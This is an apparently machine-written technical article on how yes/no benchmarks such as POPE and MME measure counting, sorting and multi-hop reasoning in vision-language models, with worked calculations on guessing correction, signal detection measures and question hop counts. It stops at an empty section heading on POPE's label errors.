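# Yes/no questions as a test of reasoning in vision-language models: counting, sorting and multi-hop inference

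## Yes/no questions in the testing of vision-language models

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption pictures, read charts and documents, and tell blind users what an image contains. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known correct answers, and usually score each model by the share of questions it answers correctly. In some of the most widely used benchmarks, every question has only two possible answers, yes and no.

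Most vision-language models have three parts, which Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, and Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, describe in much the same way. A vision encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then receives the image and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token according to the probability

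P(next token | tokens written so far, image, question).

An answer to an open question may be many tokens long, but the first token usually determines the answer to a yes/no question. The result then depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "yes" or "no" at that position.

### One scene, three answer formats

A photograph of a park shows a brown dog with a red collar lying beside a bench, a grey cat sitting on the bench, and four ducks swimming on a pond in the background. A tester can use three question formats to check whether a model recognises the dog. A yes/no question, or binary question, proposes an answer for the model to confirm or reject: "Is there a dog beside the bench?" A multiple-choice question lists candidates: "Which animal is lying beside the bench: a cat, a dog, a horse or a sheep?" An open-ended question requires the model to supply the answer itself: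 "What animal is lying beside the bench?"

The formats differ in how much of the answer they give the model, and so in how often a guess is correct. The expected score from guessing, or chance level, is 50% for yes/no questions when yes and no are correct equally often, 25% for questions with four options, and close to zero for questions with no options. Options can also reveal the correct answer. *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016), a review of the field's early datasets, describes a system that saw only the answer options, without the image or the question, and still scored about as well as simple systems that had both. People who use these models in practice also don't normally supply a list of possible answers, which *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) gives as a reason for testing models with only the image and the question.

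### Counting, sorting and multi-hop inference

Recognising the dog, or seeing that the cat is grey, means matching one part of the image to one word. Other questions about the same photograph require information from more than one part of it.

To answer a counting question such as "How many ducks are there?", the model has to find every duck, count each one once and leave out everything else. It can't tell from any single duck whether there are three or four. Sorting means putting items in order by some property, such as size or position. For example, "List the dog, the cat and the nearest duck from left to right" requires the model to locate each animal and compare their positions. Three items can be ordered in six ways and five items in 120, so if the model must give the whole order, guessing is much less likely to succeed with longer lists.

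A multi-hop question requires a chain of steps, or hops, in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one. To answer "What colour is the collar of the animal beside the bench?", the model must find the bench, then the animal beside it, then the animal's collar, and then the collar's colour. Kafle and Kanan give a shorter example, "What is to the left of the horse?", where the system must find the horse and then name what is to its left.

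All three tasks call for compositional reasoning, which means combining several recognised objects, attributes or relations to reach an answer that none of them gives alone. But a correct answer does not prove that the model combined them. In the park photograph only one animal wears a collar, so a model could identify the collar as red without using the bench at all. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the steps that the question was meant to require.

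A tester can put each of these questions in yes/no form: "Are there four ducks?", "Is the cat to the left of the dog?", "Is the collar of the animal beside the bench red?" Each version contains a proposed answer, which the model only has to accept or reject.

### How POPE works

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is the clearest example of a uniform yes/no benchmark. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* to measure object hallucination, the tendency of a model to report things that are not in the image. Every question follows the template "Is there a {object} in the image?"

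The images come from MSCOCO, a public collection whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object each image contains. Li and colleagues drew 500 images at random from those with more than three annotated objects and wrote six questions for each. Three ask about objects that are in the image, so the right answer is yes, and the other three ask about objects from the list that are absent, so the right answer is no.

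How hard the test is depends mainly on the choice of absent objects, and POPE has three variants that differ only in this respect:

- In the random variant, the absent objects are a random draw.
- In the popular variant, they are the three objects that occur most often in the whole collection but not in this picture.
- In the adversarial variant, they are the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the picture. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, give the examples of a snowboarding scene with a question about skis and a kitchen with a question about a refrigerator.

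The popular and adversarial variants are based on an earlier finding in the same study. When Li and colleagues had models write captions, roughly half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. The models also often invented objects that usually appear with those in the picture. A model that answers from expectation should therefore do worst on the adversarial questions. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the study, answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

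Each variant has 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, point out that the yes questions are the same in all three, so the 9,000 questions in total include at most 6,000 different ones. Besides accuracy, Li and colleagues report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of the objects actually present to which the model answers yes. Then

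F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 can hide a yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the image shows. Multimodal-GPT answered yes to every popular and adversarial question, so its recall was perfect and its precision was 50%. This gave it an F1 of 66.7%, although its accuracy was 50%, the chance level. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of yes answers, which makes the bias easy to spot.

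POPE is still in use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) covers an extended version with 27,000 questions on three image collections. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) again uses the three variants, although Neuhaus and Hein had by then found errors in the original labels. Li and colleagues left hallucinated numbers, attributes and positions to later work, and warned that a higher POPE score does not necessarily mean a more capable model.

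### How MME works

MME uses yes/no questions to test some of what POPE leaves out. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided the benchmark into 14 subtasks, ten for perception and four for what they call cognition, such as simple arithmetic and reasoning about code. Four of the perception subtasks test the existence, count, position and colour of common objects, each with 30 MSCOCO photographs and 60 questions. Fu, Chen and colleagues wrote the questions by hand to reduce the risk that they were already in models' training data.

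Every image has two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and each ends with "Please answer yes or no." For the park photograph, a count pair in this style might be "Are there four ducks?" and "Are there five ducks?" The benchmark measures accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, and accuracy+, the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing would score 50% on accuracy and 25% on accuracy+. Accuracy+ is a form of paired scoring, in which a model earns credit only if it answers every question in a linked set correctly.

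The results for the early model mPLUG-Owl show why pairing the questions is useful. It scored 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on the count subtask, as a model would if it gave the same answer to both questions about every image. However, the subtask has only 30 images, so each image changes accuracy+ by more than three points, and small differences between models mean little.

MME too remains current: *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) uses it alongside a multiple-choice benchmark.

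### Why the format spread

Ease of marking did much to spread the yes/no format. A program can usually mark a yes/no answer by looking for one word, though Jayakumar and Thilak show that this can go wrong. Open-ended answers are much harder to mark. Kafle and Kanan note that exact matching penalizes "dog" as heavily as "zebra" when the correct answer is "dogs". One alternative gives partial credit for words with related meanings, but it awards "black" 0.91 out of 1 when the correct answer is "white".

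Li and colleagues had a similar problem with captions. The usual measure of hallucination, CHAIR, is the share of the objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. For LLaVA, it rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description". Across four wordings of the POPE question, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. This is limited evidence that POPE is robust to wording, because LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions, and a model that always answers yes scores 66.7% under any wording. Their comparison of POPE answers with captions is more persuasive. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in the captions it wrote for the same images. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. The two models' one-word answers about the presence of objects therefore agreed well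 with their captions.

The format also makes it easy to balance the right answers, which is harder when people write questions freely. Kafle and Kanan calculated that a system answering yes to every question beginning "Is there" in COCO-VQA, a large early dataset, would score 85.2% on those questions. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that always answering yes got 68% of yes/no questions right. To correct this, they collected pairs of cartoon scenes that look almost alike but have opposite answers to the same question, so that the wording alone gives no clue. POPE's three-and-three design and MME's pairs serve the same purpose more simply.

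Yes/no questions have a fixed wording and a known chance level, so results for many models fit into one table. *Quality Assessment in the Era of Large Models* (2024) lists more accurate marking and simpler statistics among the advantages of closed answer formats. Multiple choice shares these advantages, but Fu, Chen and colleagues tried it for MME and dropped it because the models of 2023 had trouble following the longer instructions. Software has since made comparing models routine. *VLMEvalKit* (2024), an open-source toolkit, runs more than 450 model configurations on over 330 benchmarks and supplies results to a public leaderboard that includes POPE.

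A marked yes/no answer does not show how the model reached it. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom build benchmarks themselves, say that many studies reduce their tests to yes/no or multiple-choice questions to get numerical results, and so overlook the reasoning process.

### "Are Binary Questions Sufficient?"

Researchers were already debating whether yes/no questions are an adequate test in 2016, when Kafle and Kanan described the dispute in a section headed "Are Binary Questions Sufficient?" The main objection was that yes/no questions, as people typically write them, are simple and easy to answer. Two large datasets of the time, Visual Genome and Visual7W, excluded them to encourage annotators to write more complex questions.

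The arguments for yes/no questions were that they are easy to mark and can in theory cover an enormous variety of tasks. Kafle and Kanan cite SHAPES, a set of yes/no questions about coloured shapes that involve counting and spatial relations, and the balanced cartoon scenes, which proved hard for the systems of the day. They thought yes/no questions could play an important part in future benchmarks if the makers controlled bias, but that a system should be able to do more than answer them, because a blind person asking about a picture needs an open-ended reply.

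Wu and colleagues (2016) went further in defence of the format in *Visual Question Answering: A Survey of Methods and Datasets*. They noted that attention mechanisms, which let a system give more weight to some regions of an image than to others, raised overall accuracy but did little or nothing for yes/no questions. One hypothesis, they wrote, was that yes/no questions typically need longer chains of reasoning, whereas open-ended ones often only require naming a single thing.

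An experiment by Kafle and Kanan suggests another explanation. They tested the system that had won a 2016 competition on COCO-VQA, where it answered 83% of yes/no questions correctly, on 115,542 new questions about whether a picture contained any people. Half the correct answers were yes. The system got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, which Kafle and Kanan attribute to bias in its training data. A system that answers largely from the wording of a question would also gain little from better information about the image, so the pattern Wu and colleagues noticed may have had nothing to do with long chains of reasoning.

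Critics and defenders disagreed partly because the critics had in mind the yes/no questions people tend to write, while the defenders had in mind those a careful designer could write. "Is the collar of the animal beside the bench red?" takes as many hops as the open-ended version of the question. If the correct answer is yes, a model can get it right by following every hop, but also through a bias toward yes, a lucky guess, or noticing the only collar in the picture. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the model may have failed to follow the hops or failed to see the collar. It is therefore unclear, for any yes/no benchmark, how much a high or low score shows about a model's ability to reason from what it sees.

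## What a yes/no answer can reveal in principle

How much a yes/no score shows depends on how often a model would answer correctly without doing the task, and it can be calculated under stated assumptions. This section assumes a balanced test, in which yes and no are correct equally often. It also assumes that every question has one definite right answer, that the marking is accurate, and that questions are independent, so success on one doesn't change the odds on the next. The worked examples use invented models, and each adds its own assumptions about how they make mistakes.

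### One bit per answer

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If a model answers yes with probability q, each answer carries on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit of information if the model says yes half the time, less at any other rate, and none if it always says yes. Stating the number of ducks on a pond takes three bits if every number from none to seven is equally likely, and stating the order of five objects takes almost seven if every order is. A single yes/no answer therefore can't convey a count or an order, only whether the model accepts a proposed one.

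Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, even when the question is open-ended. Open-ended and yes/no questions differ in how much of that information is about the model's ability. Suppose a model can answer half the questions and guesses on the rest. If its guesses on open-ended questions are always wrong, each mark shows whether it could answer the question, which is worth one bit. On yes/no questions, half its guesses are right, so it scores 75%, and a third of its correct answers are guesses. Each mark then carries 0.81 bits, but 0.5 of those come from the randomness of its guesses, which leaves 0.31 bits about its ability.

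### Correcting for guessing

Examiners have long had the same problem with human test-takers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the usual correction, which takes off points for wrong answers:

corrected score = R − W/(C − 1),

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. With two options this is simply right minus wrong. As a share of all questions it equals A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1, where A is accuracy.

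The formula rests on a know-or-guess assumption. If a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and flips a fair coin for the others, then

A = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2, and so s = 2A − 1.

An accuracy of 50% becomes a corrected score of zero, 75% becomes 50%, and 90% becomes 80%.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a set of questions about data from industrial robots, uses a general version of the correction, (score − chance level)/(1 − chance level), to put several answer formats on one scale. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, applies the same formula with a chance level of 1/2 for a yes/no field and zero for numbers and free text. When test-takers answer every question, as models usually do, the correction stretches the scale but does not change the ranking, as Frary notes. It matters for comparing a yes/no score with a score in another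 format.

A guesser who favors one answer still averages 50% on a balanced test. For example, someone who says yes 80% of the time gets 80% of the yes questions right and 20% of the no questions. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) found this kind of bias among students answering true/false polls in class, who averaged 76.9% correct on true statements and 64.0% on false ones. If the students knew the answer equally often in both cases, these figures imply that they knew it 41% of the time and otherwise chose "true" about 61% of the time. On a test with mostly true statements, students with this bias would gain points that the correction for guessing would count as knowledge.

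A more doubtful part of the assumption is that a model either knows the answer or guesses, which leaves no room for partial knowledge. A model that is never certain but favors the correct answer on 70% of questions gets a corrected score of 40%, the same as a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random.

The corrected score also does not estimate what a model would achieve without the options, which is why Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer. People can recognise correct spellings they could not produce, so a multiple-choice spelling test gives higher scores than dictation even after the correction. Similarly, a model that correctly answers yes to "Is the collar red?" might not name the colour if asked what it is.

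### Why a yes/no test needs more questions

Lucky guesses add noise as well as points. If a model answers each of n independent questions correctly with probability A, the variance of its measured accuracy is A(1 − A)/n. The corrected score doubles the measured accuracy, which multiplies the variance by four. Substituting A = (1 + s)/2 gives

variance of the corrected yes/no score = 4A(1 − A)/n = (1 + s)(1 − s)/n.

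Now give the same model n open-ended questions, and assume that it knows the same share s of the answers and never guesses one correctly. Its score then has variance s(1 − s)/n. The ratio between the two is

(1 + s)/s = 1 + 1/s.

A yes/no test needs three times as many questions as an open-ended test to measure a true score of 50% with the same precision. For a standard error of two percentage points, that means 1,875 yes/no questions instead of 625 open-ended ones. The ratio is higher on tasks that models find harder. It is about 2.1 for a model that knows 90% of the answers and 6 for one that knows 20%, and it never falls below 2. A 60-question yes/no subtask, the size MME uses, would measure a true score of 50% with a standard error of 11 points if its questions were independent.

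Four-option questions cost less. The same calculation with a chance level of 25% gives a ratio of 5/3 at a true score of 50%.

*MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hallucination in video models, adds multiple-choice questions to its yes/no ones partly because yes/no scores fall between 50% and 100%, which makes models of similar ability hard to tell apart. Rescaling the scores widens the range but doesn't solve this problem, because the yes/no format halves the gap between two models while reducing the random variation per question much less, from a standard deviation of 0.50 to 0.43 at a true score of 50%.

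### A counting example

A model that counts badly usually still has some information about the correct number, so its yes/no score depends on which numbers appear in the questions. The know-or-guess picture leaves this out because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no information about it.

Suppose a model forms a count of the ducks in each picture and answers every question from that count. The count is correct for 40% of pictures, one too high for 20%, one too low for 20%, two too high for 10% and two too low for 10%. Assume these shares don't depend on the true number or on the question. The model then scores 40% on the question "How many ducks are there?"

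A tester can also ask "Are there exactly m ducks?" When the right answer is yes, m is the true number, and the model says yes only if its count is exact, which happens 40% of the time. When the right answer is no, the model's accuracy depends on how the tester chose m. If m is one too high, the model wrongly says yes whenever its own count is one too high, which happens 20% of the time. It therefore gets 80% of these questions right and scores (40% + 80%)/2 = 60% overall. If m is three too high, the model's count never matches m, so it gets every no question right and scores 70% overall.

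The difficulty of "Are there more than k ducks?" depends on how close k is to the true count. Suppose there are four ducks. The model correctly answers yes to "More than three?" if it counts four or more, and correctly answers no to "More than four?" if it counts four or fewer. Each happens 70% of the time. When k is three away from the true count, as in "More than one?" and "More than seven?", the model's counting errors are never large enough to change its answer, so it scores 100%.

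| Question | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no | Accuracy | Corrected score, 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many? | – | – | 40% | 40% |
| Exactly m? (false m is one too high) | 40% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Exactly m? (false m is three too high) | 40% | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| More than k? (k as close as possible) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| More than k? (k three away) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

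The same model, making the same counting errors, gets yes/no scores from 60% to 100% depending on the questions. Correcting for guessing doesn't remove these differences, because the model never guesses.

The closest "more than" questions give a corrected score equal to the open-ended score. The corrected score is the rate of yes answers when yes is right minus the rate of yes answers when no is right. For these questions, that is the probability that the model counts at least four minus the probability that it counts more than four, which leaves the probability that it counts exactly four, the correct answer. This holds for any pattern of errors, provided the model answers from a count and the wording of the question doesn't alter the count.

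Paired scoring does the same under a slightly stronger condition. If the model uses one count for both questions about a picture, only an exact count passes both "Are there four ducks?" and "Are there five ducks?", so 40% of pairs pass. If it counts again for each question, with independent errors, the first count must be exact and the second must not be five, so the pass rate falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. However, a model that answers at random would still pass a quarter of the pairs, though it would almost never give the right number if asked how many ducks there are.

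### A sorting example

A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Finding out which of the 120 orders of five objects a model would give therefore takes at least seven questions, which at best reduce the possibilities to 60, 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Most yes/no tests of ordering consist of one question about one pair, such as "Is the cat to the left of the dog?"

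The score on such pairs can be much higher than the score on whole orders. Suppose a model sorts five objects by comparing each with its neighbour in the true order, gets each of the four comparisons right 90% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The whole order is right only if all four comparisons are, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten objects there are nine comparisons, and the probability falls to 39%.

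Accuracy on randomly drawn pairs overstates how well a model sorts, even more than accuracy on neighbouring pairs does. Five objects form ten pairs, four of them neighbours in the correct order. If a model judges each neighbouring pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and never confuses objects further apart, its accuracy over all ten pairs is 96%, but it gets about a third of the full orders wrong.

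Independence is a strong assumption here, because a model that misplaces one object may get both comparisons with that object's neighbours wrong. Errors that cluster this way affect fewer orders. If each of four comparisons is right 90% of the time, the share of completely correct orders can range from 60%, if no two errors occur in the same picture, to 90%, if the four comparisons are always right or wrong together.

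Partial credit also raises the score expected from guessing. *FactoryBench* gives rankings of four items a quarter of a point for each item in the right position. A random order puts one item in the right position on average, whatever the length of the list, so guessing scores an average of 25% for four items and 20% for five. The chance of guessing a whole order of five is under 1%.

### A multi-hop example

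A multi-hop question gives a model several chances to fail. Suppose a question has h hops and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The model completes the chain with probability pʰ. If a broken chain always ends in a wrong answer to an open-ended question and in a coin flip on a yes/no question, then

open-ended accuracy = pʰ

yes/no accuracy = pʰ + (1 − pʰ)/2 = (1 + pʰ)/2.

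| Hops, each 80% reliable | Open-ended | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 76% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% |

Going from one hop to three lowers the model's accuracy by 29 points in the open-ended format and by 14 in the yes/no format. A reader might take a yes/no accuracy of 76% for moderately reliable reasoning, although the model fails to work out the answer to almost half the questions. The correction 2A − 1 gives the right figure here because the example satisfies the know-or-guess assumption exactly.

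A model that fails at one hop may instead answer about the wrong object. Asked "Is the collar of the animal beside the bench red?", it might look at a different animal's collar and answer for that one. If that collar is equally likely to match the proposed colour whether the right answer is yes or no, the average accuracy is the same as with a coin flip. But suppose the other collar never matches when the right answer is yes, and matches half the time when it is no, because the tester took the false colour from another animal in the picture. With three hops at 80% accuracy each, the model then gets 51% of the yes questions and 76% of the no questions right, or 63% overall. This choice of false colours lowers its accuracy by 12 points, much as false counts one too high lowered the counting model's by 10.

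### A shortcut with the same score

A model can also reach the three-hop score without following any hops. Suppose that in half the questions whose right answer is no, one of the named objects isn't in the picture at all. A test might ask about the collar of the animal beside the bench when there is no bench. A model that only checks whether the objects are present answers yes when they all are and no otherwise. It gets every yes question right. It also gets half of the no questions right, the ones with the missing object, so its score is

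½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

This assumes that the model recognizes objects perfectly, which is the skill POPE tests. In general, if a share d of the no questions name an absent object, the shortcut scores (1 + d)/2. A tester could not use accuracy alone to distinguish this model, which scores 75%, from the one that follows each of three hops with 80% reliability and scores 76%. Correcting for guessing turns 75% into 50%, which looks like knowledge of half the answers, even though the model never identifies whose collar it is.

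Paired scoring separates the two models somewhat. If every picture comes with one yes question and one no question, the object-checking model passes 50% of the pairs and the three-hop model passes 63%, assuming that a broken chain means an independent coin flip on each question. The better remedy is to have every no question name only objects in the picture. The object-checking model then gets 50% accuracy and passes no pairs.

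A tester who knows of a shortcut can also use its score as the baseline. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace the chance level with a floor, the best score that a rule without access to the image can reach. They report (score − floor)/(1 − floor). On one of their tasks, judging the size of body parts, 15 of 18 models did no better than a rule that gives the same number for every specimen. The formula also works with the object-checking rule as the floor. A model that scores 76% against a floor of 75% has closed 4% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

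### Certificate size

The shortcut works because some questions need less evidence than their wording suggests. Certificate size puts a number on this. Wang, Anand and Narang (2026), in *HOB-VL*, who use it to describe the questions in a yes/no benchmark, define a certificate as a set of facts whose values fix the answer whatever the values of the remaining facts. In symbols, let the answer be F(x) for a list x of true or false facts, and let a be the list that describes the picture. The certificate size is

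the smallest number of facts in a set T such that every list z that agrees with a on T gives F(z) = F(a).

Suppose a question asks whether ten statements about a picture are all true. If the answer is yes, the certificate size (the smallest number of statements that must be checked to prove the answer) is ten, because any unchecked statement could be false. If the answer is no, one false statement proves it, so the certificate size is one. A parity question asks whether an odd number of the ten statements are true. Its certificate size is ten for either answer, because changing whether any one statement is true flips the answer.

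Counting questions also vary in how much evidence they need. Suppose the pond has ten places, each with room for one duck, and four of them are occupied. Answering yes to "Are there exactly four ducks?" requires checking all ten places, while answering yes to "Are there more than three?" requires finding only the four ducks. Finding two ducks is enough to answer "Is there more than one?", and finding three empty places is enough to answer "Are there more than seven?", since at most seven ducks could then fit. The questions on which the poor counter scored 100% were also those that needed the least evidence.

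Certificate size is a property of the question and the picture, and it does not measure how much a model has to look at. A model doesn't know beforehand which of the ten statements is false. If exactly one is false and the model checks them in random order, it will find the false one after 5.5 checks on average.

A large certificate doesn't rule out a good guess either, as Wang and colleagues observe. Suppose a balanced set of questions asks whether ten statements are all true, and every no question has exactly one false statement, placed at random. A model that checks five of the ten and answers yes unless it finds a false one gets every yes question and half the no questions right. It scores 75%, even though each yes has a certificate of size ten. By contrast, on parity questions where each statement is equally likely to be true or false, a model that checks nine of the ten statements still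 has only a 50% chance of being right.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

So far a yes and a no have counted equally. Two models can have the same accuracy and very different habits, and signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, gives a way to describe them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the definitions. A hit is a yes when yes is right, and a false alarm is a yes when no is right. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, accuracy on a balanced test is

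A = ½H + ½(1 − F) = ½ + (H − F)/2.

A model with 95% hits and 35% false alarms therefore scores 80%. So does a model with 80% hits and 20% false alarms.

Signal detection theory assumes that every question produces a value on an internal scale, such as how strongly a sound or a face seems present. The values are higher on average when the correct answer is yes than when it is no, but the two distributions overlap. The test-taker answers yes when the value exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two distributions are, and the criterion sets how much evidence the test-taker demands before saying yes. In a vision-language model, a natural candidate for the internal value is how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the first token of the answer.

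If both groups of values follow normal distributions with equal spread, the two quantities are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z(H) is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution below which a share H of its values lie. Sensitivity d′ is zero for a model that can't tell yes cases from no cases. The criterion c is zero for a model without bias and negative for one that leans towards yes.

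| | 95% hits, 35% false alarms | 80% hits, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of yes answers | 65% | 50% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Criterion c | −0.63 | 0 |
| Accuracy if the criterion were neutral | 84.5% | 80% |

On this analysis, the 95/35 model is better at telling the cases apart but loses 4.5 points of accuracy to its yes-bias. A tester who looked only at accuracy would rank the two models equally.

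Guess correction also ranks them equally, because 2A − 1 equals H − F, which is 60% for both. Stanislaw and Todorov list H − F among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias. On the know-or-guess account, however, both models know 60% of the answers and differ only in how they guess. The 95/35 model says yes to 87.5% of the questions it doesn't know, and the 80/20 model to half of them. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates fits either account perfectly, so it can't show which is correct.

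The assumption of equal normal distributions has the same weakness. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no data can't test it and that it often looks doubtful. Testing it requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings, from which a tester can calculate hits and false alarms at many thresholds. A model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" could serve as such ratings if the tester has access to them.

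Some evidence from language models supports separating sensitivity from criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether manipulations meant to bias a model's responses shift its criterion without changing its sensitivity (d′). In the 14 comparisons where no condition had reached an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ three times. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed reliably in 28, though by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and its prompt together. If the same holds for questions about images, two benchmarks with different wordings could report different biases for the same model.

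Rayeed and colleagues apply both measures to vision-language models by showing a model two photographs and asking whether they are of the same animal. A model that always says yes has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so they first add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. If a model says yes to 30 questions whose correct answer is yes and 30 whose correct answer is no, both rates become 98.4%, which gives d′ = 0 and c = −2.14. These values correctly show that the model cannot tell the cases apart and is extremely biased towards yes.

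### How real models err

All of these results depend on a pattern of errors that the examples assume, and the real pattern can't be calculated. Under the know-or-guess assumption, for instance, a model can score below 50% only by bad luck. Rayeed and colleagues built a set of hard pairs in which different animals look alike and photographs of the same animal look different, and 17 of the 18 models they tested scored below 50%. Random guessing would not produce that result, but a model that judges by overall appearance would consistently score below 50%, because appearance suggests the wrong answer for every pair.

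The chance level can be wrong. *FactoryBench* calculated its chance level for numerical answers by assuming that a guesser picks every value in the range with equal probability. On questions asking for a sensor's next readings, a simple program without a language model scored 37% after correction for chance, most likely because it continued the recent trend. Models could similarly default to typical answers about images, such as two eyes or four chair legs, and these habits can only be found by testing for them.

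Real questions don't always have one right answer. Yang and colleagues describe a question about a pink shirt whose fabric also has grey and black threads, so both yes and no are defensible. A careless model can score higher than a careful one on such a question.

The largest unknown is whether models answer the way the examples assume. The counting model worked out a number and then compared it with the one in the question. A real model may answer "Are there more than three ducks?" from a general impression of a crowded pond, without forming a number, or it may count differently when the question contains one. In either case, the relation between yes/no and open-ended scores in the examples does not hold.

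## What existing yes/no benchmarks measure

A yes/no score is evidence of reasoning only if the questions require reasoning, the labels are right and the marking is accurate. Researchers have audited existing benchmarks on all three points by counting the steps that questions need, checking labels by eye and tracing how marking programs turn a model's output into a yes or a no. These audits can expose flaws in a benchmark, but they can't show how models would do on better questions.

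### Few questions need more than one step

GQA is a large set of questions about photographs, some yes/no and some open-ended, designed to test compositional reasoning. Its makers generated the questions from scene graphs, which record the objects in a photograph, their attributes and their relations. Kil, Tavazoee and colleagues (2024), in *II-MMR*, used the scene graphs to count the hops each question needs. Detecting an object counts as no hop, and each further fact, such as the colour of a banana, counts as one. By this count, 48.7% of GQA questions need no hops, as in "Is this a truck?", 47.5% need one and 3.7% need two.

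The shares matter because overall accuracy is an average weighted by them. BLIP-2, a model from 2023, answered 49.6% of the no-hop questions correctly, 42.4% of the one-hop questions and 7.7% of the two-hop questions, which gives

0.487 × 49.6% + 0.475 × 42.4% + 0.037 × 7.7% = 44.6%.

The two-hop questions contribute 0.3 points to this total. If BLIP-2 had answered all of them correctly, its score would have risen only to 48.1%.

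BLIP-2's sharp drop on two-hop questions is weaker evidence about models in general. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that often need outside knowledge, it scored 46.7% on one-hop questions and 46.5% on questions with more hops. A-OKVQA has no scene graphs, so Kil and colleagues counted hops in explanations that a model wrote. Human annotators checked 300 of these explanations and judged the number of steps correct in only 71%, so errors in the hop counts could hide a real difference between one-hop and longer questions.

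TDIUC, which Kafle and Kanan released in 2017, sorts its questions into 12 types. Object presence, the type that POPE tests, makes up 40% of the 538,868 questions in the evaluation portion. Another 22% are "absurd" questions, which do not fit the picture and should be answered as not applicable. Counting makes up 10% and positional reasoning 2%. In *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation*, Lu, Srivastava and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on a sample of TDIUC's questions.

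| Question type | Share of evaluation questions | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 40% | 92% | 62% | 78% |
| Absurd | 22% | 68% | 72% | 99% |
| Colour | 12% | 81% | 83% | 79% |
| Counting | 10% | 55% | 63% | 56% |
| Position | 2% | 42% | 54% | 37% |

LLaVA-NeXT's score on the full mix of questions would rise by 3.2 points if it eliminated its few remaining errors on object presence, and by 1.3 points if it answered every positional question correctly, although the second would be a far bigger advance. A developer who wants a higher total can therefore gain more by improving recognition.

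Part of the gap between presence and counting scores comes from the format, because presence questions are yes/no and counting questions are open-ended. If yes and no are equally common, correcting for guessing lowers LLaVA-NeXT's presence score from 92% to 84%, well above its 55% on counting. GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision fit this pattern less well. The instructions let models reply that a question does not apply, and GPT-4o may have given that reply about absent objects when the expected answer was no.

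POPE consists entirely of presence questions, and only two of MME's 14 subtasks cover counting and position. A model's presence errors might still predict how well it combines what it sees. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested this on 200 images by comparing accuracy on compositional questions about each image with the error rate on up to six POPE-style questions about the same image. The correlation was −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.09. The measurement is noisy because each image has few questions, and a single model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered the presence questions for all three models in the comparison. The result still makes a moderate or strong link unlikely.

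### Errors in POPE's labels

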